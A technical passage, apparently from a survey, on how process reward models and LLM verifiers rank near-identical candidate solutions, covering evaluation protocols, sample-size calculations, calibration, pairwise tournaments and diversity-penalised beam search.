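R = ( scorer's accuracy − random accuracy ) / ( oracle accuracy − random accuracy ).

If random choice solves 60 of 100 problems, the scorer solves 72 and oracle selection solves 80, then R is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 60%. In the two-problem example, random choice solves one problem on average, the scorer solves none and oracle selection solves both, so R is (0 − 1)/(2 − 1), or −100%.

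High pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee a high recovered share. A correct candidate that outscores eight of nine wrong ones has a pairwise accuracy of 89%, but best-of-10 won't select it. With weighted voting, a wrong answer can win even when pairwise accuracy is 100%. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the correct response scores 2, so the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2.

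### A protocol for near-identical pairs

None of the selection experiments described so far measured pairwise accuracy as a function of similarity. The following test would do so:

1. **Take the candidates from the search itself.** Record every candidate that the scorer sees, including those the search drops. The survivors alone would leave out the cases where the search discarded a correct prefix.
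2. **Label them with an independent check.** The labels shouldn't come from the scorer, from a close relative of it, or from the process that labelled its training data.
3. **Pair correct candidates with incorrect ones from the same problem.** For beam search, use pairs that competed at the same cut, and mark those that share a parent.
4. **Sort the pairs into bins by similarity.** Fix the measure and the boundaries before looking at the scores.
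5. **Report every bin.** Give the number of pairs and problems, the pairwise accuracy, the tie rate and the gap distribution.
6. **Resample by problem.** Draw problems at random with replacement, keep all the pairs of each problem drawn, and recompute the results. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

Labelling is the hardest step. A final answer can be checked against a known one, but wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer, so someone should also read the solution. The label for a partial solution has to match what the verifier estimates. If the verifier estimates whether a step is correct, people or a formal checker can judge the newest step. If it estimates the chance of eventual success, the label has to come from sampling new continuations from the same generator and counting how many succeed. Eight continuations are too few to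 distinguish a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

Some prefixes have no clear label under the second meaning. Bulut first ran four attempts per case. With so few attempts, a case with a true success rate of 0.5 would succeed at least three times 31% of the time and look better than it is. Bulut then raised the number of attempts to eight for 148 ambiguous cases, and 55 of them still succeeded only three to five times. Calling such prefixes right or wrong would add noise to the test. It is better to record the difference in success rates, or to leave these pairs out and report how many there were.

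The similarity measure should exclude the shared prefix, which would otherwise make all late siblings look alike. Edit distance and an encoder trained on mathematical steps capture different kinds of similarity, so a test can report both. Near-identical pairs may also be more common in easy problems. Comparing similarity bins within the same problems removes differences in difficulty.

Near-identical pairs in which both candidates are correct make a useful control, because the gap between their scores shows how much harmless rewording moves a score. If rewording typically moves a score by 0.03 and a flipped sign lowers it by 0.02, the verifier can't reliably separate a wrong line from a reworded correct one.

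If the mean of the gap G shrinks faster than its standard deviation from bin to bin as candidates get closer, similarity makes misranking more likely. If pairwise accuracy is the same in every bin, similarity isn't the main cause of the scorer's mistakes.

### How many pairs

To tell a true pairwise accuracy p₁ from the chance level p₀ = 0.5, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent pairs needed is about

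n = [ ( 1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / ( p₁ − p₀ ) ]².

For p₁ = 0.55, this is [ (0.980 + 0.418) / 0.05 ]², or about 780. Power of 80% means the test would detect an accuracy of 55% in four out of five repetitions.

| True pairwise accuracy | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

These numbers apply to each bin separately, and comparing two bins takes more data. A test needs about 1,380 independent pairs in each bin to show that accuracy falls from 70% for dissimilar pairs to 65% for near-identical ones.

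Pairs from the same problem aren't independent, because they share candidates and the same kinds of mistake. If each problem supplies m pairs and the results within a problem have a correlation of ρ, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten pairs per problem and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so a test that would need 780 independent pairs needs about 2,900 pairs from 290 problems. Taking 100 pairs from each problem would still require about 240 problems. Adding problems therefore helps more than drawing more pairs from the same ones.

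### What ProcessBench measures

*ProcessBench* (2024), the best-known test of step scorers, uses single solutions rather than comparing candidates. The scorer must give the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions.

A threshold turns a PRM's step scores into predictions that can be tested. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* predicts an error at the first step that scores below 0.5, and predicts that the solution is correct if no step does.

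ProcessBench has 3,400 cases. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the PRMs available when the benchmark was released generalised poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and often did worse than prompted language models. Zhang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 in their own tests and was still the strongest overall in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026). That paper's own PRM beat it by 4.2% on the MATH part, with less step-level supervision.

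Scores remain low for PRMs trained on automatically generated labels. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged 27.7, and one trained on the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues averaged 36.6. The Monte Carlo-trained PRM scored 35.2 on GSM8K but 17.9 on OlympiadBench.

Newer benchmarks extend the task to other material:

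- *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems from recent mathematical olympiads and solutions by frontier models, whose mistakes may be subtle. It marks a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from an earlier one, so scorers must also reject valid deductions from a false line.
- *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and logic, and records the type of each error and the reason for it.
- *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools. Neutral steps, which neither help nor harm, were harder to judge than good or bad ones.
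- Agent Error Bench, which *GPRM* uses, asks for the earliest critical error in an agent's run and, in a harder version, for the part of the agent responsible.

A good result on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a scorer ranks siblings correctly. Each ProcessBench case is a single solution with no competing next step, and the result depends on a threshold that a search doesn't use. Conversely, a PRM that always gives correct steps 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85 would rank every correct-incorrect pair of siblings correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, though, it would miss every error, so its accuracy on wrong solutions and its F1 score would both be zero.

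The rates at which a PRM accepts correct steps and rejects wrong ones don't determine how often it ranks a correct step above a wrong sibling. Suppose a PRM accepts 95% of correct next steps and rejects 60% of wrong ones, independently of each other. In 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of pairs, it accepts only the correct step, so it must score that step higher. In 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, it accepts only the wrong step, so it must rank the pair incorrectly. In the other 41%, both steps fall on the same side of the acceptance threshold, and either could score higher. Pairwise accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 98%. Near-identical steps probably fall on the same side more often than other pairs, since a PRM that accepts a correct step will tend to accept a wrong step that closely resembles it.

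The selection results in *AgentProcessBench* also show that judging steps is only part of the task. Models that judged steps more accurately also tended to judge whole runs more accurately, and step scores improved best-of-N selection. But oracle selection reached 77.4%, well above every practical selection method in the paper.

ProcessBench could provide the incorrect step in each pair for a sibling test, since people have marked the first error in each of its wrong solutions. Researchers could keep the steps before that error, have a generator write alternative next steps, label those, and pair the correct ones with the original error.

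### Calibration is a separate property

A scorer is calibrated if candidates that score 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups candidates into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of candidates. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome.

The scorer in the two-problem example is almost perfectly calibrated. Candidates for the easy problem have a mean score of 0.902 and a success rate of 0.9, while those for the hard problem have a mean score of 0.098 and a success rate of 0.1. With five bins of equal width, the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.002, even though the scorer rates every wrong candidate above every correct one for the same problem.

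In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in real PRMs. For each of 500 MATH training problems, they sampled eight solutions from a generator, then sampled eight continuations from every prefix to estimate that prefix's chance of leading to a correct answer. They replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts three quantiles of that chance (10%, 50% and 90%), and trained it along with a small set of added parameters. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, meant to exceed the true chance in only one case in ten.

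The table gives the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after this training, for three of the six generators.

| Generator | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Park and colleagues describe the untrained PRM as overconfident. Part of this arises because a step score can mean two things, and Qwen's PRM learned to judge steps rather than predict success. The improvement also depends on the measure. With an ECE variant that weights all bins equally, the error for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 rose from 0.098 to 0.123.

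The purpose of the calibration was to decide how many solutions to sample. If each solution is right with probability p, the number needed to get at least one right solution with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, the rule draws 2 samples when p is 0.9 and 44 when p is 0.1. Drawing only 2 samples when p is actually 0.1 would lower the chance of getting a right solution from 99% to 19%. With the original scores and the one-billion-parameter Llama generator, the rule drew about one sample per MATH-500 problem, and accuracy was 22.8%. With calibrated scores, it drew 64% of the 64-sample maximum and accuracy was 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from using all 64.

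This gain came from sampling more solutions, not from ranking them better. Park and colleagues used the calibrated scores only to set N, and they chose among the solutions using the original scores. They note that ranking doesn't need calibration, since only the order of the scores matters.

Park and colleagues' results support this when combined with those in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026). The first column of figures below comes from *Distributional Process Reward Models* and the second from Park and colleagues. Both columns use Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, which was right 79.9% of the time with a single sample.

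| PRM, before calibration | ECE on MATH | Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.035 | 84.6% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.098 | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.171 | 85.4% |

The PRM with the worst calibration was the best at selecting solutions, and ReasonEval did worse than random choice despite having a lower calibration error than Qwen's PRM. The papers measured calibration and selection on different solutions, so this compares only general tendencies.

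### Predicting a whole distribution

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald replace the fixed quantiles with a continuous curve. Park and colleagues have to choose the quantiles before training, and their model can predict a higher value for a low quantile than for a high one, which is impossible for true quantiles. The newer method uses optimal transport, which turns one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. In one dimension, the solution is a function that never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross. Two small networks learn this function from the PRM's scores and the observed success rates. The function also depends on the PRM's internal vector for the prefix, so the curve can differ from one prefix to the next.

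With Qwen's PRM, the method lowered the Brier score by an average of 43.6% on MATH and 65.9% on AIME, while the researchers' version of quantile regression lowered it by 24.7% and 46.9%. AIME is the fairer test because the MATH figures include problems used for training. The researchers' quantile regression was simpler than the original, training a single linear layer on fixed internal vectors. Park and colleagues reported much lower errors for their own version, but the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable because they give different starting errors for the same PRM and generators.

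Calibration can also make scores worse. For Math-Shepherd on AIME, the optimal-transport method raised the Brier score by an average of 52.2%, and quantile regression raised it by 62.4%. With solutions from R1-Qwen-7B, the Brier score rose from 0.172 to 0.466 under optimal transport. Both methods were trained on MATH problems, which are easier, and may have carried the higher success rates on those problems over to AIME. As in the earlier study, the final solution was chosen using uncalibrated scores, so the paper doesn't test whether calibration improves ranking.

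### Which corrections can change a ranking

Temperature scaling, the simplest calibration method, divides the logit difference d by a positive constant T, so the score becomes 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). Dividing by T can't reorder single scores, because the larger of two logit differences stays larger. With T = 2, scores of 0.90 and 0.88 become 0.75 and 0.73.

Changing T can change the order of solutions when a search averages several step scores. One of the earlier solutions has logit differences of 8 and 1, and the other has 4 and 2. At T = 1, their mean scores are 0.865 and 0.931, so the second solution ranks higher. At T = 4, the means are 0.721 and 0.677, so the first ranks higher. T doesn't affect the order when the search ranks solutions by their last or lowest score.

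Two other standard calibration methods can create ties. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. With ten bins of equal width, 0.94 and 0.92 would become the same number. Either method might improve calibration while erasing the small differences needed to rank close candidates in a search. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of two candidates if the higher bin has a lower success rate.

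Input-dependent calibration can reorder single scores because it applies different corrections to different candidates. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) gives a simple example of an input-dependent correction. Its PRM predicts a mean score μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the PRM is more certain, and then lowers the score to

s = μ − 0.5 · √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

Suppose a wrong step has μ = 0.90 and κ = 1, and a correct one has μ = 0.88 and κ = 99. The adjusted scores are 0.79 and 0.86, so the correct step now ranks higher.

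Such corrections are less able to reorder near-identical siblings. Park and colleagues attribute their method's success to information such as the type of question and the position of the step, but siblings share both, and only differences between candidates can change their order. If the PRM's internal vectors for the two steps are nearly the same, a smooth correction will be nearly the same too. Measuring pairwise accuracy within each similarity bin, before and after calibration, would show whether calibration helps.

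### A verifier that compares better than it judges

An example from document retrieval shows why the test has to match the verifier's task. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches entries in financial tables to a list of 17,388 accounting concepts. A language model writes two hypotheses about what an entry means, each covering up to six aspects, such as whether an amount is net and which period it covers. The system then retrieves candidate concepts, and a prompted verifier compares ten of them with each hypothesis. For each aspect, the verifier marks the candidate as supported or unsupported, or abstains. A candidate's score is the share of its verdicts that are "supported", not counting abstentions.

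The verifier made 5,018 calls, of which 1,790 included the right concept. It favoured that concept in 84.9% of those. The right concept had an average support of 0.916, compared with 0.543 for the others. Adding the verifier raised the share of entries with the right concept ranked first from 12.4% to 18.5%.

The same support scores barely distinguished correct hypotheses from wrong ones. Average support was 0.597 for correct hypotheses and 0.585 for wrong ones, and the AUROC for detecting a wrong hypothesis was 0.510. Ma, Wei and colleagues therefore use the scores only to reorder candidates, never to choose between hypotheses. The verifier would have seemed useless if it had been tested only on choosing between hypotheses, and its weakness at that task would have gone unnoticed if it had been tested only on reordering candidates.

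The 84.9% figure doesn't apply to near-identical candidates. The system picks ten candidates of different kinds for the verifier, keeping only the highest-ranked concept from each category profile where it can. This removes many near-duplicates before verification. The verifier also processes all ten candidates together, whereas a PRM scores each one alone.

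## Trials of remedies and what they say about the cause

When a remedy addresses only one cause of ranking errors, its results show how much that cause matters. Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidates together | The scorer reads both texts before it judges either | What the scorer knows about mathematics |
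| Finer scores | Small differences in the scorer's judgement survive rounding | Mistakes in the judgement itself |
| Merging or spreading | Similar prefixes take up fewer places in the search | Which of two similar prefixes scores higher |
| Outside checks | A program or proof checker judges a few leading candidates | The scores of all the others |

None of the experiments in this section reports separate results for near-identical pairs, so what we can infer from them about similarity depends on how each remedy works.

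### Comparing two candidates at once

A pairwise comparison model receives 3x − 6 and 3x + 6 together, so it can respond directly to the sign that differs. A PRM scores each line separately, even if it was trained on pairs, as Agrawal and colleagues' model was, so it has to produce very different scores from almost identical inputs.

A scorer that detects a difference between two candidates still has to work out which is right, for example by calculating that 3 × (−2) is −6. Reading both together should help most when the scorer can do the relevant mathematics but misses the error in a solution it reads alone.

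The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the compute it requires. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, which takes 56 calls if the model compares each pair in both orders. Each candidate appears in 14 of those calls, so the model processes 14 times as much solution text as a PRM that scores every candidate once. A beam search would repeat these comparisons at every step. The 400 candidates per step in the pilot study by Huang and colleagues would form 79,800 pairs.

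Reading each pair in only one order halves the computation but leaves the result open to order bias, a preference for one candidate based on its position. Suppose the correct candidate should lead by 0.02, but the model adds 0.05 to the score of whichever candidate it reads first. The correct candidate then leads by 0.07 when it comes first and trails by 0.03 when it comes second. Averaging the two orders recovers the 0.02 lead, but using a single order chosen at random picks the correct candidate only half the time. With a lead of 0.30, the correct candidate would stay ahead in either order, so order bias matters most for close pairs.

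### Tournaments

A knockout tournament among eight candidates needs only seven comparisons. A correct candidate that beats every rival 90% of the time has a 73% chance of winning all three rounds. That chance falls to about 48% if one rival is a near-identical wrong solution that the correct candidate beats only 55% of the time, assuming that this near-copy beats each of the other rivals 90% of the time and the draw is random. The correct candidate usually has to play the near-copy at some point, and a single loss eliminates it.

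Comparing every pair of candidates makes the ranking less sensitive to a single wrong comparison, but it helps less when two candidates are nearly identical. They should do about equally well against the other candidates, so which one ranks higher still depends largely on their direct comparison.

Pairwise results can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A PRM can't produce a cycle because it gives each candidate a single score. In a knockout tournament, the winner of a cycle depends on how the candidates are paired. Averaging each candidate's results over all its comparisons always gives an order, though the top candidates may be nearly tied.

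*LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses averages and limits the number of comparisons. It places the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, so that every candidate comes first once and second once. The candidates with the best results become "pivots", and the method then compares every other candidate with each pivot. It also compares the pivots with each other. If candidates i and j have scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ between 0 and 1, their comparison gives candidate i

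1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

of a win. Even the largest possible gap gives only 0.73 of a win, and a gap of 0.02 gives 0.505, so a narrow lead counts for little.

In the ring, any bonus for being listed first cancels out in each candidate's total. The later comparisons aren't balanced this way. The published algorithm lists the pivot second in each of these pairs, so if the prompts follow that order, the non-pivot would always get the bonus.

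The researchers tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, with 20 attempts at each task. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, or on about 47 tasks. Comparing every pair of attempts raised this to 67.4%, or 60 tasks. An earlier pairwise method called V1 reached 64.6%, between 57 and 58 tasks, with about a ninth as many comparisons. The new tournament reached 65.8% with one pivot and 67.1% with nine. Most of the gain therefore came from a small number of comparisons, and making many more added only two or three tasks.

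### Is it the format or the training pairs?

When Wang, Yu and colleagues replaced their PRM with a comparison model in the last layer of BPP-Search, they solved more problems, but the comparison model had also trained on different data. Agrawal and colleagues' results with a pairwise loss suggest that training on pairs can help even when the scorer reads one candidate at a time, although their method also changed other parts of the training.

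*LLM-as-a-Verifier* provides some evidence about the format alone, because it prompts an existing model without any training. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of different methods of choosing among N candidates. SWE-Bench Lite is a set of software bugs to fix.

| Method | Verifier calls | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | None | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Judge reads each candidate alone | N | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
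| V1, pairwise | 3N | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pairwise | 2N | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

Both pairwise methods did better than the judge that scored candidates one at a time, and training pairs can't be the reason. But each pairwise call covers two solutions, so *LLM-as-a-Verifier* processed four times as much solution text as that judge, and V1 processed six times as much. A judge that scored each candidate four times and averaged the results might have narrowed the gap.

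A clean test would train four scorers from the same base model on the same solutions:

| Training | Reads one candidate | Reads two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels, "right" or "wrong" | Ordinary scorer | Labels each of the two |
| Right-wrong pairs from one problem | Scorer with a pairwise loss | Comparison model |

The difference between the columns would measure the effect of the format, and the difference between the rows that of the training pairs. All four conditions should use the same amount of text at test time. If reading two texts helps specifically with near-identical candidates, the right-hand column's advantage should grow as the candidates become more alike.

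The same paper also tested the verifier on individual steps, which is closer to tree search. The agent sampled several next actions from the same point, and the verifier chose one. Raising the number of actions from one to nine increased success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another set of agent tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. The verifier can therefore make useful choices among sibling actions. The paper doesn't report how similar the actions were or compare the verifier with a single-candidate scorer on the same choices.

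### Finer scores

A judge model that writes "4 out of 5" gives the same score to a solution it considers barely a 4 and one it considers almost a 5. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* keeps this information by reading the probability that the model assigns to each of 20 score levels and taking the average. If the model gives 60% to level 17 and 40% to level 18, the score is 17.4. The full formula also averages over repeated evaluations and separate criteria:

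R = (1 / CK) · Σ p(v) · φ(v).

C is the number of criteria, K is the number of evaluations per criterion, p(v) is the probability of score level v, and φ(v) is its numerical value. The sum runs over all levels, evaluations and criteria. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain no signs of failure.

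The researchers tested each part on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same Terminal-Bench tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the verifier.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Using 20 score levels' probabilities instead of only the likeliest level | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria together instead of one alone | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

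Most of the gain from finer scores may come from how the test counts ties. An attempt counts as correctly ranked only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The next table shows results with half credit for ties, from a test with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 wrote its reasoning and a whole-number score. Its interface doesn't reveal token probabilities, so Gemini 2.5 Flash then used that reasoning to produce a continuous score.

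| Evaluations averaged | GPT-5.5 accuracy, ties as failures | Tie rate | GPT-5.5 accuracy, ties as half | Continuous score accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

With half credit for ties, the whole-number scores do as well as the continuous ones. This suggests that the continuous scores ordered the tied pairs little better than chance. The comparison isn't exact, because the two columns also use different models for the final score. But another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. The average score gap divided by its standard deviation rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 as the number of levels rose from one to 20. If the gaps were normally distributed, that would raise accuracy by 0.7 points, not 4.4.

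In one example from the paper, finer scores did recover real information. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. The failed attempt stopped the original query early, reran it on a copy of the database with added indexes, and compared the new query's output with that result. Rows with equal sort values can come out in a different order on the copy, so the comparison wasn't a sound test.

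The verifier's reasoning identified this flaw but often described it as minor. Over 100 evaluations, a judge with a five-point scale preferred the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would give 56 correct choices on average. Averaging over the same five levels gave 69, and using 20 levels gave 77. In this example, the model's scoring contained information that distinguished the attempts, but rounding hid it. However, the two attempts reached similar results by different routes, so their text isn't near-identical, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate their method.

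Repeated evaluation helps only with random variation between runs. If the gaps are normally distributed and the runs are independent, the rise from 74.7% to 77.5% with 16 evaluations implies that about a quarter of the variance comes from differences between runs. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited repetition would reach only about 78%. The remaining errors come from pairs that the verifier consistently misjudges. The paper likewise attributes the diminishing returns to biases that repeated evaluations share.

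A PRM has less to gain from either change because its scores are already continuous, apart from ties caused by rounding, and it normally gives the same text the same score. Using several criteria is more promising because each directs the verifier to a different kind of error. It improved accuracy by about two points and took three times as many evaluations, but repeating evaluations with a single rubric had already levelled off at a lower accuracy.

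### How much the verifier recovers

The full method uses three criteria and eight evaluations of each, so the verifier reads a pair up to 24 times. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports these results for Gemini 2.5 Flash choosing among stronger models' attempts:

| Benchmark | Candidates | Single attempt | Verifier's choice | Oracle selection | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
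| SWE-Bench Verified | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, this amounts to three of the eight extra tasks that a perfect selector would have solved. On MedAgentBench, a set of medical record tasks, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

The SWE-Bench result is weak evidence that similarity between solutions is not the main obstacle. Solutions by three different models should be less alike than five by the same model, yet the verifier recovered a smaller share of the possible gain on SWE-Bench. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

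The paper also reports gains on Terminal-Bench with other agent software, but not all of them isolate the effect of selection. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the generator, the verifier's choices reached 71.2%. The paper compares this with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, not by GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Merging similar prefixes

In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues combine two remedies in a system called Fetch. One merges similar prefixes so the search doesn't explore the same idea repeatedly, and the other makes the verifier's scores steadier. They tested the remedies separately and together, so the results show which problem reduces accuracy more.

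After each expansion, Fetch embeds the new prefixes and groups those with similar embeddings. The search then treats each group as one node, with the score of its highest-scoring member. When the search expands the node, it takes the members in order of score.

The embedding model needs training to recognise when two steps mean the same thing. The default method treats two steps as equivalent if the generator is about equally likely to write the same continuation after both. It averages the difference between the two probabilities, labels the steps identical if the average is below 0.02 and distinct if it is above 0.08, and discards the pairs in between. This could separate steps that differ by a flipped sign, since 2x − 6 = 8 is a likely next line after 3x − 6 but not after 3x + 6. But long continuations can have tiny probabilities. Unless the method adjusts for length, two very different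 steps would count as identical if the continuation had a probability below 0.02 after both.

For steadier scores, the researchers average two verifiers. On the GSM8K-based tests they also change the training labels by mixing each solution's outcome with the verifier's own predictions for later steps, a technique called temporal difference learning. Suppose a prefix has two later steps whose predicted values are 0.7 and 0.8. With the paper's weighting, the label is

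0.2 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.64 × G,

where G is 1 if the solution reached the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The label is then 0.91 or 0.27 instead of 1 or 0, so the outcome of one solution affects it less.

The researchers applied the remedies to best-first search, beam search, an efficient variant of A* search, and Monte Carlo tree search. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the four methods, in points. GSM-Plus contains altered GSM8K problems.

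| Remedy | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Steadier scores | +1.9 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Both | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |

Steadier scores account for most of the gain in accuracy, while merging mainly saves computation. Merging reduced the tokens generated per problem from 2,470 to 880 in best-first search on GSM8K, and from 59,000 to 20,300 in Monte Carlo tree search on MATH-500. It saved much less in beam search, because beam search expands a fixed number of nodes at every step. With both remedies, best-first search reached 85.2% accuracy on GSM8K using nearly the same amount of computation as best-of-10, which reached 81.9%.

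So repeatedly exploring the same idea wastes a lot of computation but reduces accuracy only slightly. This doesn't show how often the verifier ranks a wrong prefix above a near-identical right one, because merging doesn't change their order.

Averaging two verifiers can change the order, but it helps least with the closest pairs. If the verifiers are equally good and their errors are unrelated, averaging them would lower the chance of a wrong order from 24% to 16% for the earlier pair with an expected gap of 0.10 and independent errors. For the near-identical pair with a gap of 0.01, the chance would fall only from 41% to 38%.

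Merging can discard the correct one of two near-identical prefixes. Fetch reduces this risk by keeping every member of a group. In its best-first search on GSM8K, accuracy was 82.4% without merging and 82.7% with it, even though the embedding model hadn't been trained on reasoning steps and often ignored changes in numbers. With an embedding model trained on reasoning steps, accuracy was 83.6%. When Liu and colleagues instead deleted all but one step from each group, general embeddings lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with a Mistral generator. The two studies used different generators and problems, but it seems safer to postpone exploring a similar prefix than to delete it.

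The search may still never return to a postponed prefix. If the wrong expansion scores 0.91 and the correct one 0.90, the search follows the wrong one first and may finish with x = 1 before it returns to the correct one.

### Keeping prefixes apart

The maximin search of Joo and Klabjan deals with similar prefixes when it chooses which ones to keep. Instead of taking the highest scores, it chooses the set of prefixes that maximises

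J = Σ sᵢ − B · √( Σ Σ kᵢⱼ ).

Here sᵢ is the PRM's score for prefix i, and kᵢⱼ is the similarity of prefixes i and j, which is 1 when the PRM's internal vectors for them point in the same direction. The double sum runs over all ordered pairs of kept prefixes, including each prefix with itself. B sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary beam search.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument, which assumes that the PRM's scoring error changes smoothly with its internal vectors and that B limits how large and uneven the error can be. The total error over the kept prefixes is then at most B times the square root, so their true total value is at least J. A set of similar prefixes gets a large penalty because the PRM could overrate all of them at once.

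A penalty on selecting similar prefixes addresses cases where two viable prefixes share one scoring error and six non-viable ones share another. Ordinary beam search lost every viable prefix half the time in this case, whether it kept one prefix or four. With a strong enough penalty, a beam of two would take one prefix from each group and so always keep a viable one.

The rule can do the opposite when the right and wrong prefixes are similar. Suppose a beam search keeps two of three candidate first steps for the algebra problem. The wrong expansion, 3x + 6, scores 0.91 and the correct one, 3x − 6, scores 0.90. The third candidate divides both sides by 3 and scores 0.80. The two expansions have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the division. With B = 0.3, the results are as follows:

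| Prefixes kept | Sum of scores | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and correct expansions | 1.81 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| Wrong expansion and division | 1.71 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Correct expansion and division | 1.70 | 0.48 | 1.22 |

Ordinary beam search would keep both expansions. Maximin search keeps the wrong one and drops the correct one, because the penalty lets it keep only one and it still chooses between them by score. It still has a correct prefix here because the third candidate, dividing by 3, is also a valid step. If that candidate had been wrong, maximin search would have discarded the only correct prefix.

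The theoretical guarantee has the same limits. Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty can reject a beam of only non-viable prefixes, but they assume that the best viable prefix is less similar to the rest of the beam than the prefix it would replace. A correct prefix that nearly matches a wrong one in the beam may not meet this condition. The smoothness assumption also fits flipped signs poorly, because it implies that the PRM's errors on two prefixes differ by at most B√(2 − 2k). If the expansions have true values of 0 and 1, the errors differ by 1.01, so B would have to be about 5. The penalty for keeping any two prefixes would then be at least 7, far more than the largest possible sum of their scores, which would make the guarantee useless.

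### What the 17 to 35 percent measures

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improves PRM-guided search by a relative 17–35% on average. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary PRM-guided beam search, then that of maximin search. Both used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, with at most 16 or 64 candidates at a time. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Generator and budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average relative gain |
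|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 87.4 → 88.9 | 72.4 → 76.8 | 8.9 → 16.7 | 13.3 → 15.6 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 87.5 → 89.3 | 76.6 → 78.8 | 15.6 → 16.7 | 17.8 → 17.8 | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 88.9 → 89.8 | 63.2 → 63.8 | 4.4 → 8.9 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 26% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 91.4 → 91.2 | 66.4 → 70.2 | 7.8 → 8.9 | 6.7 → 7.8 | 9% |

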